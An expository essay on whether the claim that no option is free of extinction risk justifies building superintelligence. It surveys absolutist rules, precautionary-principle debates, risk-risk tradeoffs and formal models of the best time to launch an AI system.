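# Extinction risk with and without advanced AI: whether "no option is free of risk" justifies building it

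## What the objection says and the terms it uses

A society able to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, can build it, delay it or decide never to build it. Humanity could die out whichever it chooses. The AI might pursue aims incompatible with human survival. Without it, a nuclear war, an engineered virus or a large asteroid might kill everyone, and people might lack the technology to prevent this because they had not built the AI that would have invented it.

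Some people hold that it is wrong to develop AI that has any chance of ending humanity. The objection is that humanity could also go extinct if no one develops it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people are choosing between trajectories that each have their own hazards, not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture".

The objection applies only to people who would want a global ban on advanced AI even if the chance of extinction were one in ten, or one in a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom takes as a starting point, want a ban because they think advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Anyone who believes that can favour a ban just by weighing the odds, without holding any special principle about extinction.

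### The terms

*Extinction risk* is the probability that every human dies within a stated period. *Existential risk* also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) warns of one such outcome, a "false utopia" in which people live on but have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Cremer and Kemp object that the dominant approach to studying these risks defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, which ties the whole subject to one group's idea of what is valuable. Existential risk is always at least as large as extinction risk, so comparing one path's existential risk with another's extinction risk is biased against the first path.

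*Background risk* is the risk of human extinction from everything other than advanced AI, such as an asteroid impact. It can be expressed as a *hazard rate*, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small rate adds up over time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes a rate of 0.1% a year, purely for illustration. At that rate, the chance of extinction is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

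*Transition risk* is different in kind: people take it once, in moving to a new state. Launching superintelligence is the case at issue here. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, makes the contrast clear. As Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, recounts, some of the physicists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceedingly small, wrote that further work on the subject was highly desirable, and went ahead. That gamble was over within moments. The danger of nuclear war, which the same technology created, has come round again every year since. (Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has "step risk" for what the philosopher Toby Ord and most later writers call transition risk.)

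Superintelligence has to be broad, so the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, does not qualify. An *aligned* AI is one that reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend. A superintelligence that is not aligned could be disastrous. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

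### The argument in four steps

*Absolutism* is the view that no benefit can justify an act that carries or adds any probability of human extinction. The objection to it runs:

1. Absolutism forbids any act that carries some probability of human extinction.
2. Every option open to humanity carries some probability of human extinction, and that includes renouncing advanced AI.
3. So absolutism forbids every option, and its defenders must revise it or give it up.
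4. So people should rank the options by their total risk of extinction, from all causes together, and prefer the lowest.

The second premise is hard to deny, and the third follows from the first two. The step from the third premise to the last is the most disputed. Ranking by total risk is only one way to revise the rule, and showing that the rule needs revision does not show which revision is right.

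An older debate, about the precautionary principle, has the same structure. In its strong form, the principle requires regulators to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm until someone has established that the step is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that this rule "leads in no direction at all", because in the cases that matter every step creates some risk, and so does doing nothing. For example, a ban on a pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one. Sunstein's argument applies the third premise to environmental law but does not go on to the fourth. He offered no particular replacement for the principle, and asked only that regulators look at a wider range of effects.

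Other writers tried to repair the principle, but not all of their versions rank options by total risk either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that uses the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner would apply the rule only when nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes, the people deciding care little for gains above the minimum they can secure, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

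Gardiner's rule favours refraining from building superintelligence if extinction by AI is realistic and extinction by war or disease is not, whatever the totals might be. If extinction is a realistic outcome of every path, all the worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer one path over another. The result therefore depends heavily on how seriously one takes the background risk, and the second premise's "some probability" does not settle that.

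An absolutist could make a still simpler repair to the first premise by forbidding only acts that add to the probability of extinction, instead of all acts that carry one. Refraining from building AI does not make an asteroid impact more likely, so refraining would be permissible and building would not. This is the added-risk test, which judges an act by the new risk it creates and gives no credit for other risks it removes. The fourth premise expresses the rival net-risk test, which judges an act by its effect on the total risk.

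Absolutists do not always stick to the added-risk test. The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept a risk of extinction once will find reasons to accept it again, until the accumulated risk makes extinction nearly certain, so the line should be drawn now. But the post would allow development to continue if AI convincingly lowered the overall risk of extinction, even if AI brought risks of its own. This exception concedes most of the fourth premise, though it leaves the burden of proof on those who want to build AI.

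### Risk-risk tradeoffs

The idea of judging a measure by all its effects on risk comes from the study of health and safety regulation. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) traces the term "risk-risk" to a 1981 book by Lester Lave. The fullest early treatment is *Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies in which efforts to protect people caused new harm, such as air pollution controls that produced hazardous solid waste. A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which reducing one risk creates or increases another. Graham and Wiener call the risk a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the risk it creates or increases the "countervailing risk".

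Aspirin eases a headache, but it can upset the stomach or, more rarely, bring on Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) uses this example to argue that regulators should weigh risks as sensible doctors do. A doctor who tolerated no side effects would prescribe almost nothing, and one who ignored them would hurt patients. The aim is to achieve the largest net reduction in risk, counting any new risks created, while keeping an eye on the cost of the analysis.

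Sometimes a better option avoids the tradeoff. US regulators reported in 1997 that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weakening the airbags would have spared some children but saved fewer adults. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant protected both groups. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls this a "risk-superior" move. The idea is useful when someone presents building superintelligence and renouncing it as the only choices.

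In these terms, a ban on superintelligence has a target risk, extinction caused by AI, and a countervailing risk, extinction by something that AI would have prevented. But Rascoff and Revesz complain that analysts look for the harmful side effects of regulation and overlook the helpful ones, which biases them against regulating. They also use aspirin as an example, since people now take it to lower the risk of a heart attack. By the same reasoning, anyone who counts the loss of protective technology against a ban should also count in its favor any other dangers it averts, such as weapons that a more capable AI would have helped someone to build.

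Regulators learned about airbags by counting deaths and changing the rules, but nobody can learn that way from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) regards this inability to learn from experience as the best argument for acting in advance. But precautions against one catastrophe can bring on another, and Wiener wants analysts to examine those tradeoffs also. Baum (2019), for example, published a risk-risk analysis of using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids.

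This literature supports the objection less than its defenders might hope. It shows that side effects are everywhere and that ignoring them is foolish, but it takes the goal of reducing overall risk as given. Its discussions of airbags and pesticides contain no argument against the absolutist view that gambling with the whole species differs morally from prescribing aspirin.

### Three claims about refraining

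People who press the objection often conflate three claims: that refraining from building superintelligence leaves a risk of extinction above zero, that it leaves a substantial risk, and that it leaves more risk than building would. Only the first is obvious, and the second premise requires only that one. Getting from the ranking in the fourth premise to a recommendation to build requires the third claim, which is far stronger.

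Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk over the next century is 1% and that an aligned superintelligence would remove all of it, which is a generous assumption. Launching then lowers the total risk only if the transition risk is below 1%. If superintelligence would remove only half of the background risk, the transition risk must be below about 0.5%. Someone who puts the transition risk at 10% can therefore agree that refraining is dangerous, accept the net-risk test, and still conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

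The second claim also has opponents. A commenter on the forum post agrees that many catastrophes are moderately likely over the coming decades, and that some could disrupt civilisation for millennia, but calls the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". Over a longer period, Binder points out, extinction is certain if the hazard rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, and almost any gamble that could end the danger eventually becomes worth taking. That is true, but that point may be thousands of years away, and the argument gives no reason to take the gamble this decade.

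Bostrom comes close to asserting the third claim in a 2003 paper, where he concludes that the way to minimise overall risk seems to be to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He reasons that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. Building it early might provide help against later dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, while building it late would add its risk to those dangers. This is an argument for building it sooner rather than later, and it assumes that nobody can make renunciation last. It does not show that a world which really did renounce superintelligence would be in more danger than one which built it.

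Much of the public disagreement is about facts of this sort. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a long-running technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who hold sharply opposed views on the subject, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will develop and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

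### Four responses

Four responses to the objection differ in how much of the argument they accept. Absolutists can reword the first premise to forbid adding to the risk of extinction, so that not building advanced AI remains permissible. Defenders of the net-risk view accept all four steps and favour whatever makes extinction least likely, even if that means building it. Others, including Bostrom in 2026, give most weight to the deaths of people now alive, and compare launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A fourth group accepts the ranking by total risk but expects waiting to carry less of it, because the background risk of a few more years or decades may be much smaller than the transition risk that safety research could remove in that time.

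## The absolutist view that no one may add to the risk of extinction

Most justifications for putting other people at risk assume that somebody will survive. A driver endangers pedestrians, but pedestrians also ride in cars, anyone the driver injures can claim damages, and a town with too many crashes can lower the speed limit. Extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits of the gamble, receive compensation or learn from the mistake. Absolutists conclude that no benefit can outweigh extinction.

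The philosopher Hans Jonas came close to this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), where he wrote that people should give more heed to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, complain that Jonas never says how much more. Absolutists would say infinitely more, at least where the doom is extinction.

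Absolutists can also point out that nobody has agreed to the gamble. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, who asks the passengers, Altman had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous AI might end.

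Lack of consent alone does not justify an absolute prohibition, though. If every person had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, and Häggström accepts that the medical idea of informed consent does not apply to whole societies. He asks instead for a democratic decision by well-informed voters, but a prohibition would not be absolute if voters could lift it. The absolutist has to add that people may risk their own lives, but that a majority has no more right than a company to risk the lives of those who voted no, or of children who could not vote.

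Absolutists arrive at different rules depending on which of these arguments they rely on. Extinction is equally final whether a virus or an AI causes it, so its finality is a reason to prevent it from any source. The arguments from consent and authority concern what people do to one another, so they don't apply to an asteroid.

### Four absolutist rules

At least four rules could go by the name of absolutism:

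- The *no-risk rule*: never choose an option that carries any probability of extinction.
- The *no-increase rule*: never raise the probability of extinction above what it would be if you refrained.
- The *clean-hands rule*: never be the agent whose act causes extinction.
- The *extinction-first rule*: make extinction as improbable as possible before anything else counts.

The no-risk rule fails because refraining from advanced AI also leaves some chance of extinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar rule by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which rules out any act with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. If every act might be followed by extinction, the rule excludes every option. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem". Better evidence cannot solve it, because the rule requires a probability of exactly zero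 and no option has one.

The objection that no option is free of risk does not defeat the no-increase rule. Under that rule, the baseline is the probability of extinction if you refrain, so refraining cannot add to the risk. The objection fails against the clean-hands rule for a similar reason. Someone who declines to build an AI, and then dies in a pandemic that the AI might have stopped, did not start the pandemic. Whether letting a disaster happen can be as bad as causing one is a further dispute. Both rules would permit people to refrain whether the background risk was 1% a century or 50%.

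Both rules need an option that counts as refraining, and a government may not have one. A company can refrain by not building the system, but a government that bans it has acted. Steel makes this point about environmental law in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Some writers defend regulation by saying that the duty not to do harm outweighs the duty to do good. Steel replies that passing a regulation is an action, so the duty not to do harm also covers the regulation's own bad effects. Similarly, the no-increase rule may require every company to stop without permitting any government to make them stop. If a ban would raise the chance of extinction, the rule seems to forbid the ban as well.

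The extinction-first rule also survives, but as a strict version of the net-risk test, which most absolutists would not welcome. Lee-Stronach shows that a rule can coherently compare options on the most important value first and use lesser values only to break ties. Lee-Stronach ranks respect for persons highest, and replacing it with the total probability of extinction gives the extinction-first rule. Some option always comes out best or ties for best, so the rule never forbids every option. But if building superintelligence would lower the total probability of extinction by one in a trillion, the rule requires people to build it, whatever else they might lose.

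The rule would also govern nearly everything else people do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the view that great art is worth more than any quantity of lesser goods. Anyone paid to attempt a masterpiece has some tiny chance of succeeding, so if any chance is enough to justify the spending, all charitable money should go to art and none to relieving poverty. A government that gave preventing extinction the same priority would spend everything it could spare on asteroid telescopes and vaccine research, and nothing on pensions unless they helped humanity survive.

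An example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose that the chance of extinction over the next century is 3% if nobody builds superintelligence and 2% if somebody does, and that AI accounts for half of the 2%.

| Rule | May people refrain (3%)? | May people build (2%)? |
|---|---|---|
| No-risk | No | No |
| No-increase, comparing totals | Yes | Yes |
| No-increase, without credit for risks removed | Yes | No |
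| Clean-hands | Yes | No |
| Extinction-first | No | They must |

If the no-increase rule compares total risk with and without AI, it permits building AI in this case but does not require it. To forbid building it, absolutists need the stricter added-risk test, which ignores the risks that AI removes. The finality of extinction cannot justify ignoring those risks, because death by disease is equally final, so absolutists must rely on the arguments from consent and authority.

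### Crossing the street

Ordinary acts also carry tiny probabilities of catastrophe. Häggström notes that whenever he crosses a street, he might start a chain of events that ends in a global disaster. Wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped start the First World War. He guesses that the chance for each crossing is greater than 10<sup>-30</sup>. If a new AI model had only that probability of ending civilisation, he would not object to its release.

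If the clean-hands rule covers every act that might cause extinction, it forbids both crossing the street and staying at home, since either could start a chain of events that ends in extinction. The no-increase rule has the same problem if it counts only the risks an act adds and not those it removes. If it counts both, following it requires knowing whether crossing the street makes extinction slightly more or slightly less likely, and nobody knows that. Both rules are therefore as useless as the no-risk rule unless they make some allowance for tiny probabilities.

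Huemer sees three ways for an absolutist to treat uncertainty. The first is to forbid any act that has any chance of causing the forbidden outcome, which again leads to paralysis. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to cause it, but that rule would almost never apply, and even people who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could not use it to forbid a launch. The remaining option is to set a probability threshold and hold that benefits can justify a risk only below it.

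The right threshold is hard to determine. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harms.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter". In 2023 he set his own at 2%, partly because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might help against them. Häggström won't name a figure, but says his is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. So a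 person can strongly oppose current AI development without being an absolutist.

### Two permitted gambles that add up

Thresholds have their own problem. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised it against absolutist theories in general in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory tells you to shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person, and you cannot tell whether the skiers know they are about to cause avalanches.

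Suppose the theory permits a shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and each of the two skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory then permits each shot on its own but forbids firing both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person rises to about 7.8%. Smith and Jackson also imagine a marksman good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange if that single shot were wrong but using two bullets were permissible.

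The same thing can happen with extinction. If the threshold is 1%, two independent AI projects that each carry a 0.7% chance of killing everyone are permissible separately, but together they carry a chance of about 1.4%. (Successive releases of AI models raise the problem in a practical form.)

One reply bases moral prohibitions on the claims of individual people. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that the status of each person matters, not that of a sum of persons. On this view, neither skier has a complaint, because neither faces more than a 4% chance of dying innocent, and no individual faces the 7.8% chance that at least one of them does.

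Huemer finds odd results even in ordinary cases. Suppose the limit on risk is 10% per person. A soldier could then end a just war by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, since each resident's risk is only 10%, but could not end it by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. Huemer also points out that the reply fails when two acts threaten the same person. Extinction is such a case, because both AI projects threaten everyone, so each person's risk rises to 1.4% along with the total.

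Absolutists could instead apply the threshold to the total risk from a series of acts. Huemer objects that this would abolish criminal justice, because a court system that tries millions of people will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, however careful each jury is. But everyday extinction risks, unlike the risks of wrongful conviction, remain tiny when added together. If eight billion people each crossed ten streets a day for a century, with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of ending the world each time, the total probability would be about three in a million billion. Even if Häggström's figure were a billion times too low, the total would be only about three in a million. A limit of, say, one in a thousand for everything people do in a century would allow all those crossings and still rule out a 1% gamble on superintelligence.

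Huemer's other objection to this reply, which is harder to answer, is that it is unclear whose acts count towards the total. If each company counts only its own, ten companies can each take a risk of just under 1%, for a combined risk of almost 10%. If everybody's acts count, what one company may do depends on what its rivals did last year. It would be bizarre to run juries this way, but governments already limit pollution in roughly the same way. Somebody would still have to divide up the allowance, and the absolutist principle doesn't specify how.

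Tarsney replies that a moral theory of this kind judges single choices, and a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices, because you could have shot either alone. But if your only options were to hit both or neither, you would face a single choice with a 7.8% chance of killing an innocent person, and shooting would be wrong. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. Applied to AI, this reasoning would also encourage developers to split one large gamble into several small ones.

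Tarsney also offers a reason for a particular threshold, based on whether one option dominates another. An option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. In the simplest cases, the morally safe option dominates the risky one only when the risky one has at least a 50% chance of breaking the rule. Used alone, this test would not forbid a launch with a 49% chance of killing everyone. Tarsney presents it as a minimum that any such theory must respect, and leaves room for stricter principles.

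A reply by Isaacs, which Tarsney mentions, seems better suited to AI. It permits a risky act only if the agent knows that the act will not break the rule. People ordinarily know that crossing the street will not end the world, but the developers of a superintelligence might be unable to know that about launching it. This separates the two cases without an arbitrary numerical threshold, though the threshold problem arises again for anyone who doubts that a person can know something while there is still a chance of being wrong.

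Lee-Stronach proposes a different solution, which limits how much good consequences can count when they are weighed against a serious wrong. Suppose causing extinction counts as a loss of 1,000, and all the good an act could do never counts for more than 10. No act with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction can then be worth it, whatever the benefits. The benefits of a second gamble count for less than those of the first, because the first has used up part of the 10. The rule therefore does not approve two gambles separately and then reject them together. Lee-Stronach concedes that the limit needs a defence, since it is unclear why a benefit to one person should count for less because other people also benefit.

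The Smith and Jackson problem therefore does not force absolutists to approve of building superintelligence. They can set a limit on risk for humanity as a whole, or cap the value of the benefits. Either way, they must accept some small probability of extinction, so they disagree with people like Aaronson about how high that probability can be.

### When precaution forbids itself

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over whether precaution defeats itself. Turner and Hartzell set out an argument that the philosopher Neil Manson made in 2002 about what he called the "catastrophe principle", which demands precautions against any activity that could lead to catastrophe, however weak the evidence. Manson compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. The standard reply is that some other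 god might punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe.

Sunstein argued more broadly that strong precaution forbids every option, first in 2003 and again in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He suggested that many people fail to notice this because they mind losses more than missed gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones that kill more people, and tend to believe that nature is benign. These tendencies could lead someone to worry about AI and forget about pandemics, but Sunstein's explanation is no argument against an absolutist who remembers pandemics and still denies that anyone may add a risk from AI.

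Steel's answer starts from the form of every precautionary rule, which says that if an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and the evidence meets a certain standard, people should take a certain precaution. Regulators can adjust each part to suit the case, but the precaution must then satisfy two conditions, which Steel together calls proportionality. *Consistency* requires that the rule justifying the precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires regulators to choose the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency condition.

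Steel argues that a minimum standard of evidence is not enough, because the harms of the precaution may meet that standard too. Similarly, if renouncing AI leaves a 3% chance of extinction, a no-risk rule with a 1% threshold would still prohibit renouncing it.

Steel's treatment of climate change in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* shows how consistency works. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel regards climate change as a possible catastrophe because it could seriously harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which Steel does not regard as a catastrophe. A rule against catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it. The reviewer complains that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe. That complaint does not apply to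 extinction, since everyone can agree on what it would mean for every human to die.

AI is a harder case than the carbon tax because renouncing AI as a precaution could itself lead to extinction. Under Steel's method, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, regulators would first choose a safety target, such as human survival, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent rule. A rule against anything that could conceivably lead to extinction is inconsistent, because it forbids both building AI and renouncing it. Requiring a plausible mechanism may not help, since an asteroid that nobody can deflect is a plausible way for renouncing AI to end in extinction. Regulators would have to keep raising the standard until only the danger from AI met it.

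A limit on extinction risk can rule out building advanced AI but allow going without it only if the evidence against building it is stronger. If the chance of extinction is 10% with superintelligence and 1% without it, a rule that bans anything above 5% is consistent and favours a ban on superintelligence. If the figures are reversed, the same rule forbids giving up superintelligence. Efficiency is a further test, because a temporary pause or strict limits on certain systems might protect people as well as a permanent ban while sacrificing less.

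Steel's repair therefore helps someone who wants a ban and has good evidence that AI is the greater danger, but not an absolutist who wants the ban to hold regardless of that evidence. The clean-hands rule and the strict form of the no-increase rule never needed the repair, because neither forbids inaction. Their defenders still need to explain why a person may not take a small risk with everyone's life to remove a larger one.

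## The net-risk view that we should choose whatever makes extinction least likely

Defenders of the net-risk view doubt that anyone can explain this. They reason that if survival matters enough to make a gamble wrong, it should also be able to make a gamble right when every alternative is more dangerous. In their view, we should judge each option by the total probability of extinction, whatever the cause.

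Whether the net-risk view favours building superintelligence depends on how dangerous a launch would be today, how quickly safety research is reducing that danger, and how likely humanity is to go extinct from another cause in the meantime. Binder's 2021 model shows how these factors combine.

### The best moment to launch

Binder assumes that people can launch a superintelligence whenever they choose and that the outcome is final. If the system is aligned, humanity fulfils its potential and is safe from all other dangers, which is a strong assumption; if it is not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

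Call the background hazard rate δ, and let S(t) be the probability that humanity is still alive at time t if nobody has launched anything. In each short period humanity loses a fraction of whatever chance it had left, so S(t) falls at the rate δS(t). If δ is constant, S(t) = e<sup>−δt</sup>. Let A(t) be the probability that a system launched at time t would be aligned, which rises as safety research progresses. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and the system then has to be aligned, so the chance of success is the product:

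P(t) = S(t) × A(t)

The best time to launch is when this product is largest. Its rate of change is S(t) × (A′(t) − δA(t)), where A′(t) is the rate at which the chance of alignment is rising. Waiting helps as long as that expression is positive, and stops helping when

A′/A = δ

On this view, people should wait to launch advanced AI as long as each year of research raises the chance of alignment by a larger percentage than the annual background risk of extinction. Suppose a system launched today would have an 80% chance of being aligned, and another year of research would raise that to 82%. This is a proportional gain of 2.5%, so waiting the year is worthwhile unless the background risk is above about 2.5% a year.

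To find the highest acceptable risk, Binder assumes that the launch risk R, which is 1 − A, shrinks at a constant rate λ. The chance of alignment then rises at the rate λR, and the condition for the best moment becomes λR/(1 − R) = δ. Solving for R gives

R* = δ/(λ + δ)

The table gives the results for three levels of background risk, assuming the launch risk starts at 10% and λ is 10% a year. The last row counts only natural hazards, for which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

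| Background risk per year | Highest launch risk worth taking | Best wait | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 1% | About 9% | 1 year | Just under 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | About 0.001% | 91 years | About 0.01% |

Launching at once would carry a 10% risk in every row. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years cuts the total risk to about a third of that, and most of what remains comes from the wait. Waiting longer stops helping once the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, because another year of research would then remove a tenth of it, or 0.1 percentage points, and add the same amount of background risk. With a background risk of 1% a year, waiting barely reduces the total.

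The speed of safety research matters just as much. With the background risk still at 0.1% a year and the starting launch risk at 10%, research that cuts the launch risk by 50% a year instead of 10% shortens the best wait from 23 years to about 8, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait is also short, about 10 years, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Below about 0.9% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately and accept the full 10% risk. Two people may therefore both want to launch soon, one because they think safety research is fast and the other because they think it is slow.

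Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Aaronson's limit of 2% would be right in this model if the background risk were about 0.2% a year. But the formula is a rule for humanity, and the people who decide may worry more about their own survival. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year even if the chance of human extinction is only 0.1%. It would then launch AI at a risk of 9%, when humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

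Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger, by making a launch safe enough to tempt a selfish actor but still too risky for everyone else. This is plausible if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first. But if the selfish actor was going to launch anyway once the risk fell to 9%, a technique that lowers it to 8% makes everyone slightly safer.

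The condition also covers only the next moment. Safety research might make no progress for five years and then produce a breakthrough that halves the launch risk. Anyone who applied the rule during those five years would launch too early. Binder notes this limitation, which matters in practice because nobody knows when stalled research will resume.

### When waiting brings no safety

The model has the troubling implication that if waiting does not make the system any safer (A′ is zero), any constant background risk favours launching at once, however dangerous the system is.

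Suppose a superintelligence has a 99% chance of killing everyone, research cannot lower that chance, and the only other dangers are natural. Launching today gives a 1% chance of success. Launching next year gives very slightly less, since an asteroid might strike first. Never launching gives no chance, because the hazard rate never falls and extinction eventually becomes certain. So the best choice in the model is to launch today.

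Hardly anyone would accept this, even among people who like the net-risk view. Without the launch, humanity could expect to last about another 870,000 years. Binder's model gives those years no weight, since it counts only whether humanity eventually reaches permanent safety. If people care instead about surviving the next thousand years, their chance is 99.9% without the launch and 1% with it.

The period that people care about can therefore determine whether launching is the less risky choice. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk stuck at 10%, launching makes extinction less likely than never launching only over periods longer than about 105 years. If the launch risk is stuck at 99%, the threshold is about 4,600 years. A net-risk calculation is incomplete without a period, because someone who wants to minimise the risk over this century can reach the opposite conclusion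 from someone who wants humanity to last for ever.

The result also depends on the background risk staying above some fixed level. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 2% each year as people get better at preventing wars and pandemics. The hazard over all future time then adds up to 0.05, which leaves humanity a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence. A launch with a 10% risk would then be a mistake, now or at any later date. Economists have modeled whether people could make the background risk fall like this, which depends partly on economic growth and technology.

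### Moving faster through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely over the whole future. They count all existential catastrophes, not just extinction, but leave out natural hazards. They start with a curve of the hazard rate over time. The area under the curve is the cumulative risk, and if that area is X, the probability of surviving for ever is e<sup>−X</sup>. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If it falls quickly enough, the area is finite and humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe.

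Now suppose that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Progress then takes humanity through a series of levels, some more dangerous than others, and faster progress means spending less time at each. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a level that lasts fifty years instead of a century carries a risk of about 4.9% instead of 9.5%. Speeding up would therefore reduce the total risk, even though people living through it might see the hazard rate climb and conclude that progress was making them less safe.

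Stopping has the opposite effect, because if technology stays at a level with any risk at all, the area under the risk curve grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner had already argued that faster growth shrinks the area under the curve in a 2020 essay, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted as *Stagnation is the real risk*. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation* states the conclusion more boldly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

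That conclusion assumes that advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, and faster progress may bring it sooner. Someone who cares about how long humanity lasts could then prefer to stop at a level of technology where the yearly risk is low.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the future might be safer because people will be richer. They imagine a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard, for instance by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner accepts risky technologies as they arrive. As people get richer, another 1% of consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises for a time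 and then falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in models of pollution.

Whether humanity can survive under the planner depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last. The planner keeps spending more on safety until the benefit of another 1% of consumption, which is proportional to C<sup>1−γ</sup> where C is consumption, equals the extra risk multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The risk the planner will tolerate therefore also shrinks towards zero, and humanity can survive. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls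 fast enough to prevent catastrophe, even under the planner's best policy.

In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, a standard value, and start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They put today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year and have it start to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving forever from today is then about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

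Some of these values were chosen to make the illustration clear, but the size of the effect is still informative. Speeding up growth in general brings only a modest benefit in this model. If the ten-year leap required launching a superintelligence that added a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, humanity would be worse off.

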